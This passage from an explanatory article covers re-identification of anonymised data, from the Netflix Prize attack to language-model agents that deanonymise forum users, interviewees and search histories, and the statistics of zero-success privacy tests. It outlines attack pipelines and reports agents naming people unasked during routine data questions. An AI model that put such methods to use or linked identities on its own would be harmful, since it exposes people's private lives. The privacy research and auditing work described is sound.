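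Publishing more people's records gives each person little extra protection. In the formula, doubling the number of records only doubles the expected number of false matches, while each further known rating divides it by $1/q$. Studies of location data support this. In *Unique in the crowd* (2013), de Montjoye and colleagues found that four places and times singled out 95% of 1.5 million mobile phone users. Critics replied that the figure would fall sharply in a larger dataset, and El Emam estimated that only about 1% would be unique among some 20 million people.

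Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye (2021), in *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets*, tested his method on data where they knew the true share of unique people. From a sample of 200,000 people and two known points, it predicted that 30% of a million people would be unique, but the actual share was about 70%. Their own model puts the share at 93% for 60 million people and four known points. That figure is extrapolated from data on one million people. The lower bound they could prove is only 22%, which is still millions of people, or 87% with five points.

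Demographic data becomes just as revealing once it includes enough attributes. *Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models* (Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye, 2019) estimates that 15 demographic attributes would make 99.98% of people in Massachusetts unique, and extends the figure to Americans in general. This estimate comes from a statistical model fitted to census samples, and nobody has identified people by name at that rate.

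The same study addresses the objection that a match in a sample might be wrong because the right person's record is unpublished, and cites the Netflix release as an example of sampling. Rocher and colleagues trained their model on 1% samples to predict who was unique in the full population. When it gave a person more than a 95% chance of being unique, it was wrong about 7% of the time on average. An attacker can therefore often tell from the sample alone whether to trust a match. The model gives Sweeney's match for Governor Weld a 77% chance of being correct, which would rise to 99.8% if the hospital data had also included his number of children.

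### What a test by Netflix could have found

If Netflix had first tested the release by searching it for names, addresses or card numbers, it would have found none in the 480,189 records. An attempt to match the records to a voter list would also have had a success rate of zero, because a voter list and a table of film ratings have no column in common. Both results would have been correct, but neither would have shown whether Narayanan and Shmatikov's attack would work.

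No single field in the data looked identifying, and hardly any was on its own. For all but the rarest films, hundreds of subscribers had given the same rating. An attacker identified a subscriber by combining ratings, and which ratings helped depended on what the attacker knew about that person. A tester could not have listed the quasi-identifiers in advance, because any of the 17,770 films could serve as one.

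Netflix seems to have given some thought to outside information. Narayanan and Shmatikov report that it appears to have left out ratings that subscribers had made public on its own website, which it could find itself. But it could not control what subscribers posted on IMDb, wrote in blogs or told colleagues at lunch, then or later, and it could not recall the data once people had downloaded it. After someone has linked a subscriber's record to a name, the subscriber cannot escape by opening a new account elsewhere under a pseudonym, because discussing the same films there could lead back to the name.

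Narayanan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Robust de-anonymization of large sparse datasets*, look back on a decade of similar attacks and conclude that the privacy of databases should rest on "provable guarantees rather than the absence of known attacks". They would require whoever holds the data to prove that nobody can link it to individuals.

That is a demanding standard, and it limits the data available to researchers. Tens of thousands of teams worked on the Netflix data, and no comparable public release followed. In their open letter, Narayanan and Shmatikov regretted the cancellation of the second contest and suggested letting researchers analyse such data through an online system instead of downloading it.

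### The same attack by language-model agents

Narayanan and Shmatikov had to invent a scoring formula and tune it to the data, so an organisation might reasonably have assumed that few attackers would go to that trouble. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language-model agents could do the matching from general instructions.

The experiment used 1,000 subscribers drawn at random from the Netflix data. For each target, two, four, six or eight ratings were taken from that person's record. About half of these ratings were moved by one star, and the dates were shifted by up to 21 days in either direction. The agents received the altered ratings along with the 1,000 records and had to identify the target's record. They could write and run code but could not search the web. They were told to compare films, stars, dates and overall patterns, but not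 how large a difference to tolerate.

For comparison, the researchers ran the classical method with date tolerances of 14 and 21 days. The table gives the share of targets that each attacker identified. The agents' figures are averages over three random draws of 1,000 subscribers.

| Known ratings | Classical method | GPT-5 | Claude 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 56.0–60.2% | 79.2% | 53.3% |
| 4 | 90.5–91.8% | 94.8% | 97.3% |
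| 6 | 96.7–97.1% | 97.4% | 93.1% |
| 8 | 98.3–98.8% | 99.0% | 97.3% |

With four or more ratings, the attackers performed similarly. With two, GPT-5 did much better than the classical method, while Claude 4.5 did slightly worse on average and varied widely between draws. Ko and colleagues read failed runs and found that Claude often left several plausible candidates unresolved. GPT-5 more consistently used weak clues, such as which date was slightly closer, to choose between them.

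Part of GPT-5's lead may come from the design of the test. The classical method includes the eccentricity rule, so it gives no answer when two records score almost equally, which must happen often with only two ratings. In this test every target was among the 1,000 records, so a lucky guess counted as a success and giving no answer counted as a failure. A real attacker would not know whether the target was in the data, so a method that sometimes reports no match would be more useful to them.

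The 79% also can't be compared directly with the 68% from 2008. The earlier simulation had more accurate ratings and dates but searched 480 times as many records, and by the formula above, a pool of 1,000 records produces 1/480 as many false matches. The later experiment doesn't show that agents could find people in the full release from two ratings.

It does show that the attack no longer requires a specialist to design it. With instructions that anyone could have written, the agents did about as well as a purpose-built algorithm, or better. But they received the target's ratings in a table with the same columns as the release, which made matching easier. In other experiments, Ko and colleagues gave agents search histories and interview transcripts, and the agents had to find the matching information on the web themselves.

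## How do language models re-identify people from ordinary text?

The agents in the Netflix experiment worked with two tables that had the same columns, but most of what people write isn't organised in tables. No database command can join Dana's message about the bassoon and her new epilepsy drug to a music school's staff page. Somebody has to read both, notice that each mentions the bassoon, and judge whether that is a coincidence. A skilled investigator could always do this, but it took hours per target, so people who wrote under a pseudonym could reasonably expect that nobody would try.

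### From columns to clues

Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, divide the work into four stages and compare each with the Netflix attack.

First, a language model reads what a person has written and lists the clues to their identity. For Dana these would be the instrument, the harbour town and the drug. Narayanan and Shmatikov did not need this stage, because the Netflix data was already a table.

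Next, software searches for candidates. It turns each list of clues into an embedding, a series of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and finds the people whose embeddings are closest. It can then match "woodwind tutor on the coast" to "teaches the bassoon in a small harbour town", which a search for matching words would miss.

A language model then compares the target with a shortlist of candidates and picks the most likely match, or none. The Netflix formula could only add up matching ratings, but a language model can also detect mismatches, such as a candidate who moved away too early or has the wrong job.

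Finally, the attack gives each match a confidence score and discards matches that score below a threshold, much as the eccentricity rule did in the Netflix attack. An agent with web search can carry out all these steps using the whole web as its pool of candidates.

### Three tests with known answers

Researchers can measure such an attack only if they know who the targets are, so Lermen and colleagues used people whose accounts they could already link. They collected the LinkedIn profiles of 987 people who had linked to them from Hacker News, a technology forum. A language model removed names, web addresses and other direct identifiers from the forum accounts, and the attack had to find each person's account among about 89,000. This in effect tests a sanitiser that leaves most quasi-identifiers in.

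For the other two tests, they split Reddit users' histories in half and tried to match the halves. One test separated posts in the main film forum from posts in five smaller film forums. The other separated earlier comments from later ones, with a one-year gap between them.

The results are given as recall and precision. Recall is the share of targets that the attacker identifies correctly, among those who have a match in the pool. It equals the attack success rate if each of those targets counts as one attempt. Precision is the share of the attacker's guesses that are right. An attacker who guesses only when very sure will have high precision but low recall.

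The best-known result is 68% recall at 90% precision, from the Hacker News test with the pool cut to 1,000 accounts. With 1,000 targets, this would mean 759 guesses, 683 right and 76 wrong, and no guess for the other 241 targets. The table gives the results for the full pools. The classical method adapts the Netflix attack.

| Test | Targets | Candidates | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision | Classical method at 99% precision |
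|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn to Hacker News | 987 | about 89,000 | 54.2% | 45.1% | 0.1% |
| Reddit film forums | 9,781 | 9,781 | 8.5% | 2.8% | 0% |
| Reddit, earlier to later | 5,000 | 10,000 | 67.3% | 38.4% | 0.2% |

The film test was much harder because the attack could use only what people had said about films, and about half of the users had mentioned just one film in both places. Recall at 90% precision was 3.1% for those users and 48.1% for users who had mentioned ten or more films in both places.

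The comparison with the classical method somewhat favoured the language model. In the Hacker News test, the classical method had a fixed list of 332 attributes, such as employers, cities and programming languages. In the test of earlier and later comments, it used only the forums each person had posted in. The gap therefore reflects both the extra information a language model can extract from the text and its better matching. A real attacker using a language model would also have that extra information.

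Comparing candidates one by one helped most when the attacker had to be nearly certain of a match. In the Hacker News test, embeddings alone gave 4.4% recall at 99% precision, and adding a model that reasoned about the shortlist raised recall to 45.1%.

People who link their forum account to their LinkedIn profile are not trying to hide, so they are probably easier to find than most. Lermen and colleagues accept this, but argue that the rate of wrong guesses should carry over to other people. Even if it does, precision also depends on how many targets have a match at all. Let $\pi$ be the share who do, $r$ the recall, $m$ the share of those people for whom the attack picks somebody else, and $f$ the share of people without a match for whom it picks anybody. Then

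$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + \pi m + (1-\pi) f}.$$

Every target in the table had a match, so $\pi = 1$ and $f$ had no effect. Most of a real attacker's targets may not be in the pool. Lermen and colleagues calculated from the Reddit comments that even if only one target in 10,000 had a match, the attack could reach 9% recall at 90% precision.

That figure may be too high, because it requires $f$ to be at most about one in a million, and the test had only about 5,000 people without a match. The calculation must have used a threshold at which the attack made no guess for any of them, and then treated $f$ as zero. If $f$ were one in 5,000, a test of this size would still show no false matches 37% of the time, but precision would be about 4%.

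Lermen and colleagues also gave an agent descriptions of 338 Hacker News users, again without direct identifiers, and let it search the web. It named 226 of them correctly and 25 wrongly, at a cost of one to four dollars each.

### The scientists' interviews

On 4 December 2025 Anthropic published transcripts of 1,250 interviews about how people use AI at work. An AI system called Anthropic Interviewer conducted the interviews, and Anthropic redacted some identifying details before publication. The system asked the 125 scientists among the participants to describe a recent research project from first idea to final output.

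A research project can identify a scientist almost as well as a name can. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Tianshi Li (2026) found 24 interviews that seemed to mention published work and had a language model search the web for the publications. Li checked the model's seven most confident matches and accepted six. Some were theses, which identify the interviewee because they have a single author, whereas a paper with several authors only narrows the choice. Each attempt cost less than 50 cents and took about four minutes.

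Anthropic told Li that the participants had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts, and that it had advised them not to share identifying information if they wanted to stay anonymous. It called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". In Northeastern University's *Anthropic’s ‘anonymous’ interviews cracked by professor with an LLM*, a spokesperson says Anthropic follows rigorous de-identification protocols in research where people expect anonymity.

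This defends the release without disputing the matches. People can agree to publication without expecting to be identified. Li points out that the interviewer told participants from the general workforce that what they shared "won't be personally attributed to you". Some of the scientists had criticised colleagues or admitted doubting their own technical skills.

Lermen and colleagues ran their own agent on the same collection and judged that it had correctly identified 9 of 33 scientists who had talked about past research. The agent named two others wrongly and refused or gave no answer for the remaining 22. Ko and colleagues found six people, but could not tell whether they were the same six Li found, because neither team publishes names. All three teams checked their matches against public records but did not confirm them with the interviewees, so the true counts could be somewhat higher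 or lower.

Li's re-identification rate also depends on the denominator, since the six scientists identified are a quarter of the interviews that mentioned a publication but only 5% of all the scientists. Scientists are also unusually exposed, because universities and journals put their work online under their names. In *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026), attackers confidently and correctly named an average of 51% of professors but only 6% of actors.

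### Search histories and ordinary questions

In 2006 the internet company AOL published its users' search histories with numbers in place of names. Ko and colleagues used a web-searching agent to try to identify the people behind 40 of these histories. They chose histories with repeated searches about the same places, jobs, institutions or interests, and excluded those in which people seemed to have searched for their own names. In 10 of the 40 cases, the agent proposed a name that the researchers could corroborate from public evidence.

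In one case, the searches concerned a specialised profession, local institutions and certain kinds of venue. Many people matched each clue, but only one person in the public records matched all of them. Identifying the person behind a search history also links them to any searches about illness, money trouble or a family crisis.

Ko and colleagues picked histories that looked promising, so their result of 10 out of 40 can't be generalised to the average AOL user. In another experiment, they gave an agent 30 masked ChatGPT conversations from a group of at most 12 people whom they knew, so they could check its answers more reliably. The agent identified one person, correctly.

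In all these experiments, someone was trying to identify people. Ko and colleagues also tested whether an agent would do so without being asked. They made 60 pairs of ten-row tables. One table in each pair identified the people in it, the other was anonymous, and exactly one person appeared in both. The user then asked the agent an ordinary business question, such as whether customers who write more reviews also spend more.

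Claude 4.5 identified the shared person in 46 of the 60 cases, the OpenAI model o4-mini in 24, and GPT-5 in 8. When the user instead asked the agent to find anyone who appeared in both tables, GPT-5 succeeded in 51. GPT-5 was therefore able to make the link but usually did not do so when asked the business questions. An instruction to protect privacy reduced Claude's rate on the business questions from 77% to 7%.

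The rates will probably be lower elsewhere, because real tables are larger and contain people who resemble one another, and because Ko and colleagues designed every task so that the agent had to combine both tables. Still, a threat model that includes only hostile attackers would leave out an analyst who asks an innocent question and gets a name in the reply.

### Why a zero has a date

Attackers can improve after a sanitised text is released, while the text stays the same. In *Stronger Re-identification Attacks through Reasoning and Aggregation*, Charpentier and Lison (2025) measured how much more a better attacker can recover from the same text. They used 127 court cases from Pilán and colleagues' benchmark, with the personal details masked. The attack looked up related documents and had a language model fill in the masked details one at a time, so that each answer could help with the next.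 It then repeated the process in different orders and combined the answers.

Using legal reports and summaries of the kind available on the web, the attack recovered 14.5% of the masked details exactly. With a version of the same model trained to reason before answering, it recovered 15.3%. These rates rose to 48.7% and 57.2% when the attacker's library also contained the original judgments.

The attacker's success depended far more on what it could look up than on reasoning, which helped mainly when there was plenty of material to reason about. An attacker who already holds the original judgments is a deliberate worst case. The percentages count recovered details, many of which would not name anyone. Both versions of the model were small, so the results do not show the most an attacker could have recovered in 2025.

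An attack that identifies no one with one model may succeed with another model available at the same time. In one set of 53 sanitised interviews, Li and colleagues identified no one with Gemini 3 Flash, four people with GPT-5.1 and six with GPT-5.4 mini. Wen and Li report a larger gap on 143 selected transcripts, where a small model from April 2025 identified 42% of the people and a model from July 2026 identified 95%.

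Newer models may not need to search. *Frontier models need only one text* (Iyyer, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 identified who wrote 55% of about 15,000 anonymous peer reviews for a 2020 machine-learning conference. The reviews had never been public, and the model had no web access, list of candidates or writing samples to compare. It relied on what it had learned in training, and its accuracy depended on how much of a person's writing it had seen. Researchers who publish constantly are therefore close to the worst case, and the attack is less likely to identify people who have written little online.

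Results on the same reviews also varied widely among the five models in the study, from 5.4% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash to 55.4% for Fable, according to *审稿人匿名的时代结束了！Claude一句话就能找出谁是谁* (一水, 2026), an article in the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI. Someone who tested the reviews with a weak model in November 2026 would have badly underestimated the risk from stronger models available that month.

Time alone seems to matter less. In July, Li and colleagues repeated some of their attacks with the same three models they had used in April or May. The outcome changed in 4 of 51 cases, about as often as when they repeated an attack on the same day (3 of 51).

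But the public record also grows. In the seventh case that Li examined, the interviewee's main project still seemed to be under review at a journal or conference. The search found earlier papers by a similar group of authors, and Li did not count the case as a success. Once the paper is published, the same model may be able to identify the person from the same transcript.

A zero attack success rate therefore depends on the attackers available at the time of the test and the information they could find or had learned. SurrogateShield's developers can repeat their June 2026 test with each new model and improve the program if it fails. That would protect future messages, but users could not take back those they had already sent, and a provider that kept them could try again with a better model.

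## How much can zero successes in a finite test rule out?

Even if attackers stopped improving and SurrogateShield only ever faced Claude Haiku with the June 2026 prompt, the zero would still come from a sample. Haiku attacked 196 values, while real users would send millions. A low success rate could easily have produced no successes in 196 attempts, and a short calculation gives the highest rate that is still plausible given this result.

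### The rule of three

Let $p$ be the true success rate, meaning the share of all such values that this attacker would recover. Each attempt fails with probability $1-p$. If the attempts are independent, the probability that all $n$ of them fail is

$$(1-p)^n .$$

A sanitiser that leaked 5% of values would have about a 1 in 23,000 chance of showing no successful attacks in 196 attempts. One that leaked 1% would show none 14% of the time, and one that leaked 0.1% would show none 82% of the time.

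By convention, statisticians rule out the rates that would have given a clean result less than 5% of the time. The highest remaining rate is the 95% upper confidence bound. Setting $(1-p)^n = 0.05$ and solving for $p$ gives

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small. Hanley and Lippman-Hand explained this "rule of three" to doctors in 1983. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons reporting series of operations without complications.

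For 0 successes in 196 attempts, the bound is 1.52%. If users sent a million values, a rate of 1.52% would mean about 15,200 recoveries. Haiku would have to fail about three million times in a row to lower the bound to one in a million.

The true rate may be far below 1.52%. Estimating it requires a prior, which is a view of how likely each rate was before the test. Two common priors meant to be neutral give different expected rates here, 0.5% and 0.25%. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends basing the prior on what is already known instead. For SurrogateShield, that includes the argument that a random invented value carries no information about the real one. This argument is a good reason to expect exact recovery to be very rare, but the 196 attempts add little support to it.

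*SurrogateShield* (Jathanna, 2026) suggests that invented values are safer than Presidio's placeholders, but its test is too small to show this. Haiku tried to recover the same 196 values under each method and recovered three, all under Presidio. If the two methods leaked equally, there would still be a one-in-eight chance of all three recoveries being under Presidio.

The bounds for particular types of value are looser, at 5.5% for the 53 personal names in the test and 16% for the 17 place names. Haiku recovered 12% of the place names from Presidio's placeholders, so the test can't rule out that SurrogateShield leaks place names at the same rate.

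A tester who calculates a separate bound for each type also has more chances to be wrong. With 22 types, the probability that all the 95% bounds hold could be as low as 32%. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (Colombi, Beraha and colleagues, 2026) starts from a simple correction, which replaces $3/n$ with $\ln(M/0.05)/n$ for $M$ types. If 100 queries each contained all 22 types and the attacker recovered nothing, the corrected bound would be 6.1% for all the types at once, compared with 3% for a single type.

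### When attempts fail together

The 196 values came from only 100 queries, and values in the same query may not be independent. If Haiku misinterprets a query, it will probably miss every value in it, and a clue that reveals an employer may also reveal a town. If attempts to recover the values in a query always succeed or fail together, the test amounts to 100 attempts and the bound rises to 2.95%.

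For cases in between, survey statisticians use an effective sample size,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho},$$

where $m$ is the average number of values per query and $\rho$ is the correlation between them, from 0 (independent) to 1 (all alike). With $m = 1.96$ and $\rho = 0.5$, the 196 values count as about 132, and the bound is 2.2%.

A test with no successes provides no way to estimate $\rho$. *Absence of Fluoride Varnish–Related Adverse Events in Caries Prevention Trials* (Garcia, Gregorich and colleagues, 2017) reports no bad reactions among 2,424 children who received 10,249 dental treatments, so it gives three upper bounds on the rate: 0.035% if treatments of the same child were independent, 0.092% if their correlation was 0.5, and 0.148% if it was 1. SurrogateShield's result could likewise be given as a range from 1.52% to 2.95%.

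Even 2.95% may be too low, because Claude Sonnet wrote all 100 queries from one set of instructions and they may be alike. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) points out that safety tests for language models often contain many prompts built on the same few templates. With ten prompts per template and a correlation of only 0.1, the effective sample is about half the nominal one. If the same held for the 100 queries, the bound would be roughly 5.5%.

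### Common failures and rare ones

Kaur's main subject is how far a clean result should change someone's mind. Suppose you think a model gives harmful answers either to 1 prompt in 1,000 or to 1 in 2,000, and you consider the two equally likely. The model then answers 520 test prompts, the number in the widely used AdvBench collection, without a harmful answer. The likelihood ratio compares how probable this result is under each rate:

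$$\frac{(1-0.001)^{520}}{(1-0.0005)^{520}} = \frac{0.594}{0.771} = 0.77.$$

Zero successes multiply the odds of the higher rate by 0.77, which lowers its probability from 50% to 44%, so the test provides very little evidence against it. If the two candidate rates had been 1% and 0.5%, the same result would have lowered that probability from 50% to 7%.

The table gives the chance of seeing zero successes at four true success rates. The figures for 196 attempts come from applying the same formula to SurrogateShield's test, and the others are Kaur's.

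| True rate | 196 attempts | 520 attempts | 10,000 attempts | 100,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 13.9% | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 82.2% | 59.4% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 98.1% | 94.9% | 36.8% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.8% | 99.5% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

Kaur concludes that people who dismiss safety tests altogether are overcorrecting. A clean result from a few hundred prompts is strong evidence against failures that happen once in a hundred attempts, but almost no evidence against failures that happen once in ten thousand. Kaur assumes that no one could feasibly run more than 100,000 independent prompts. Even if all 100,000 came back clean, the result would not halve the odds of any given failure rate below about 14 in a million relative to a rate half as high.

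Kaur also calculates that a clean result is sometimes stronger evidence than a single failure. With 520 prompts, this holds when the higher candidate rate is above about 0.13%. But if the candidate rates are 1% and 0.5%, you would expect about five failures at the higher rate and three at the lower, so a single failure also favours the lower rate, though less strongly than a clean result does.

A better attacker can make a zero more informative without a larger sample. Kaur gives the example of a testing campaign that would find a problem 90% of the time in an unsafe model and 10% of the time in a safe one. If one such campaign finds nothing, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. A fixed list would need about 4,400 prompts without a failure to do the same if the unsafe model failed on 1 in 1,000 prompts and the safe one on 1 in 2,000. The whole campaign counts as one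 attempt, however many prompts the tester tries, because each prompt depends on the answers to earlier ones.

The tester has to run the campaign on a model already known to be unsafe to know the 90%. The nearest equivalent for SurrogateShield is the attack on Presidio's placeholders, where Haiku recovered only 1.5% of the values. Haiku may be bad at this task, and a trial on text with obvious clues left in would have helped to show whether it is.

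### Which messages, and which attacker?

All these bounds assume that the tested records are a random sample of the records that matter. Kaur explains that without some such link between the two, a clean test puts no limit on failures in real use. For example, a sanitiser might fail whenever somebody mentions an unusual job. If 1 in 10,000 test messages mentions one, a test of 196 messages will be clean 98% of the time. But if half of the messages in real use mention one, the sanitiser will fail on half of the messages it processes.

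SurrogateShield's test queries were about invented people, whom no attacker could look up. Jathanna defends this choice by saying that there is no public collection of real queries with the personal details marked, and that creating one would expose the data the program is meant to protect. That is a fair reason, but the 1.52% still applies only to queries like the ones tested. The figure of 15,200 recoveries in a million therefore also assumes that real users' queries resemble those Claude Sonnet wrote for the test.

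The attacker has to stay the same too, because the $p$ in the formula is Haiku's success rate with one particular prompt.

### A low average can hide exposed people

Even with a correct bound on the average risk, we know little about any one person's risk. Imagine two sanitisers with a million users each. The first gives every user a 0.1% risk of re-identification. The second protects 999,000 users perfectly and leaves the other 1,000 certain to be re-identified. The average risk is 0.1% in both cases, and a test that attacks 196 randomly chosen users once each will record no successes 82% of the time with either sanitiser, so the tester can't use that result to tell them apart.

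*Residual-PAC Privacy* (2025) discusses an extreme version called "name and shame". For each person, the mechanism publishes the full record with a small probability and otherwise publishes nothing. If that probability is 1 in 1,000, the mechanism releases very little information on average, but it will publish the full records of about ten people out of 10,000.

Real data can be uneven in a similar way. *The DCR Delusion* (2025) examines synthetic data, artificial records generated to resemble real ones. Publishers often check that the artificial records are not too close to the real ones. In one experiment, the researchers tried to tell, for each of 1,000 real records, whether the generator had been trained on it. All the synthetic datasets passed the usual checks.

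The researchers measured the attack on each record by its AUC, the probability that the attack scores a dataset made with the record higher than one made without it. Guessing gives 0.5. The AUC was below 0.6 for 800 of the records, but at least 0.8 for 54. Selecting in advance the 100 records that a vulnerability score ranked highest helped only partly, because it missed many of the vulnerable ones.

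Leakage can also be widespread. *Subgroup Membership Inference Audits of Differentially Private Synthetic Text* (2026) tested text generators fine-tuned on real records without privacy protection. Between 77 and 94% of the records it scored left a detectable trace. The most exposed tenth accounted for 20 to 37% of the leakage, compared with 10% if it had been spread evenly. The traces were 50 to 100 times as strong as those from protected generators, which leaked much less in total but with a larger share coming from a few records.

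### Conformal Privacy Auditing

Finding the exposed people requires a result for each document. *Conformal Privacy Auditing* (Huang, Haffari and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that gives each document an ambiguity set, a list of people who might be its subject. The list is long enough to include the right person with a chosen probability, such as 95%. If it has only three names, the attacker has nearly identified the subject.

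The auditor first specifies an attacker, including its model, prompt, background information and pool of candidates. For each document, the attacker gives every candidate a probability. Suppose it gives Ana 60%, Ben 25% and Cho 10%, and spreads the remaining 5% over the others. A candidate's score is their own probability plus the probabilities of everyone ranked above them, so Ana scores 0.60, Ben 0.85 and Cho 0.95.

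The auditor then runs the attacker on documents whose subjects are known and records the correct person's score each time. With 100 such documents and a target of 95%, the cutoff is the 96th smallest of these scores. The ambiguity set for a new document contains everyone whose score is at or below the cutoff. If the cutoff is 0.90, the set in the example consists of Ana and Ben.

The guarantee assumes that the new document comes from the same source as the other 100 and is exchangeable with them, meaning that it could have swapped places with any of them without changing the odds. The right person's score is then equally likely to take any of the 101 places in the ranking, so the chance that it is among the lowest 96 is at least 96/101, or just over 95%. This holds however good or bad the attacker is, provided the right person is in the pool.

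Huang and colleagues tried the method on the 1,268 court cases in Pilán and colleagues' benchmark. With the same released texts, the median ambiguity set shrank from all 1,268 cases when the attacker's file on each case held only basic metadata to one when the file held keywords from the case.

A person can be easy to identify even when the ambiguity set is large. In a test with descriptions of famous people, the median set had 120 names out of about 400, yet the attacker's first guess was right 47% of the time. The sets were large because they also had to include the people whom the attacker ranked badly. Huang and colleagues suggest that publishers could withhold documents with small sets, but in this test that rule could have released many documents whose subjects the attacker would have guessed on the first try. The 95% guarantee is also an average over documents, so it could fail much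 more often for one kind of person than for another.

The cutoff comes from one attacker's scores, so it may be wrong for other attackers. Huang and colleagues set it for an attacker who had ten known blog posts by each author, then tested it on an attacker who had only one post by each. The sets contained the right author 83.5% of the time instead of 95%. They recommend recalculating the cutoff whenever the model, prompt, background information or sanitising technique changes. They state that the method gives "no universal protection against unknown or unanticipated attacks".

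## What can a zero miss because of how success is counted?

All these calculations depend on what the tester counts as a success. Suppose an attacker reads the version of Dana's message with an invented name and email address. After a web search, the attacker reports that the writer has epilepsy and teaches a woodwind instrument on the coast, and that a music school in one harbour town lists only one bassoon teacher. The table shows four ways to score this report.

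| What counts as a success | Did the attacker succeed? |
|---|---|
| Stating the exact name or email address that the sanitiser replaced | No |
| Stating a private fact in any words | Yes, the epilepsy |
| Naming the writer | No |
| Giving enough detail for someone else to find the writer | Yes, the staff list |

If every attack ended like this, the success rate would be 0% if success meant recovering an exact value or a name, and 100% if it meant learning a private fact or being able to find the person.

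### Exact words and close guesses

SurrogateShield's zero attack success rate counts only exact matches. Kim, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) give some idea in *Privasis* of how much such a count can miss. They had language models sanitise invented medical, legal and financial records, each with an instruction listing the details to remove or make vaguer. They then looked for three kinds of leak. In a direct leak, the original value is still in the text. In an inference leak, a second model guesses the exact value from the sanitised text. In a proximity leak, the second model's guess from the sanitised text is not exact, but it is at least as close to the true value as its guess from the original record.

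When GPT-5 did the sanitising, 67% of the leaks were direct, 8% were inference leaks and 25% were proximity leaks. A test that accepted only exact answers would have missed the proximity leaks. For GPT-OSS-120B, it would have missed 38% of the leaks. Human checkers agreed with 98% of the 140 proximity leaks found in o3's output, so few of these seem to be scoring errors.

Xin and colleagues found a wider gap between measuring by wording and measuring by meaning. Their attacker picks a record using three reworded facts about a person, and a language model then scores how much of that person's original record the picked one reveals, from 0 (everything) to 1 (nothing). For comparison, they also ran a version that used word overlap for both the search and the scoring. The table shows results for MedQA, a collection of patient descriptions from US medical exam questions.

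| Text released | Privacy score by wording | Privacy score by meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Original, unchanged | 0.71 | 0.15 |
| After Microsoft's Azure tool for removing personal details | 0.73 | 0.26 |
| After GPT-4o sanitised and paraphrased it | 0.83 | 0.33 |

Even the unchanged text looks fairly private when measured by wording. This is mostly because the word-based search often chose the wrong record when the attacker's facts were reworded. With a better search method, the unchanged text scored only 0.28 by wording and the Azure output 0.34, but the paraphrased text still scored 0.66, twice its score by meaning.

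Xin and colleagues conclude from the 0.26 that 74% of the information was still available after the Azure tool had run. The 74% is a share of the information, not of the patients an attacker could identify. Much of that information consists of symptoms and lab results, which a hospital sharing records for research would want to keep. Keeping it becomes a privacy loss when someone who already knows a few facts about a patient can find the record and read the rest. In this test, the attacker found the right record 79% of the time.

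### Details, records and people

The success rate also depends on whether the tester counts details or whole records. In Kim and colleagues' standard test, GPT-5 hid 90% of the details it was meant to hide, but only 74% of the records had no leaks. If failures were independent, a sanitiser that hides each detail 90% of the time would fully clean 73% of records with three details each.

In a harder test, GPT-5 hid 79% of the details but fully cleaned only 16% of the records. One miss failed a record, and the instructions more often asked GPT-5 to hide a whole group of details, such as everything about locations. Neither test shows how often GPT-5 would fail on ordinary documents, because Kim and colleagues built the standard test from records that their own sanitising method had handled perfectly and the harder one from records on which it had failed.

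Counting by person can also change the result. *Subject-level Inference for Realistic Text Anonymization Evaluation* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined 675 legal and online documents, many of which describe several people. Even when a sanitiser had masked over 90% of the identifying passages, the share of personal details that an attacker could not infer fell as low as 33%. Sanitisers that concentrated on one person in a document left the others substantially more exposed.

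### Naming a person and finding one

For AgentDoxx, Wen and Li started with 822 people who had answered questions on Reddit under their own identities and linked to web pages about themselves. A language model extracted facts from those pages and wrote an invented interview with each person about using AI at work. The model described employers and publications without naming them, and reviewers removed names that had slipped through. Human judges could not tell the invented interviews from real ones.

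The attackers were language models, most of them with web search. They could suggest several names for each interview, and an attack succeeded if any name matched the right person, allowing for nicknames and small misspellings. This allowance could occasionally count someone else with a similar name as a match. Wrong names, blank answers and descriptions such as "a historian at a major university" all counted as failures.

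The five best set-ups named the right person in 47 to 48% of the interviews. Allowing several guesses makes the attack look more accurate than it was, because most of the suggested names were wrong. But the models' confidence ratings often showed which names were correct. For the six strongest set-ups with search, 18 to 45% of all suggested names were correct, compared with 89 to 97% of those rated high-confidence. These rates apply to people with a public profile, not to the general population.

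Wen and Li then tried several defences on 143 of the interviews. At least one of 12 attackers had already identified the interviewee in each of these. The table gives the share of people identified.

| Defence | Average of 12 attackers | Best single attacker |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.1% | 97.2% |
| Presidio masks names, places and similar details | 62.0% | 85.3% |
| Presidio, then paraphrasing | 45.9% | 65.7% |
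| Deleting passages that a trained model marks as identifying | 35.1% | 55.9% |
| Replacing true details with false ones | 34.2% | 56.6% |
| Telling the attacker's model to protect privacy | 21.6% | 58.0% |

A publisher might care most about how many people at least one attacker can identify. Wen and Li put this at 85.3% after masking. Kimi K3 reached 85.3% on its own, so the combined figure must be higher unless the other 11 attackers identified nobody that Kimi missed. When false details replaced the true ones, no attacker succeeded on 44 of the interviews, so at least one succeeded on the other 69%, twice the average rate. Some models detected that the false details contradicted the rest of the interview, treated them as transcription errors and kept the right candidate.

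The privacy instruction produced the lowest average and the only zeros, with two of the 12 set-ups identifying nobody correctly. GPT-5.6 Terra, on its highest reasoning setting, gave no names, while Gemini 3.1 Pro named someone in four cases and was wrong each time. Without the instruction, each had identified more than 95% of the same people.

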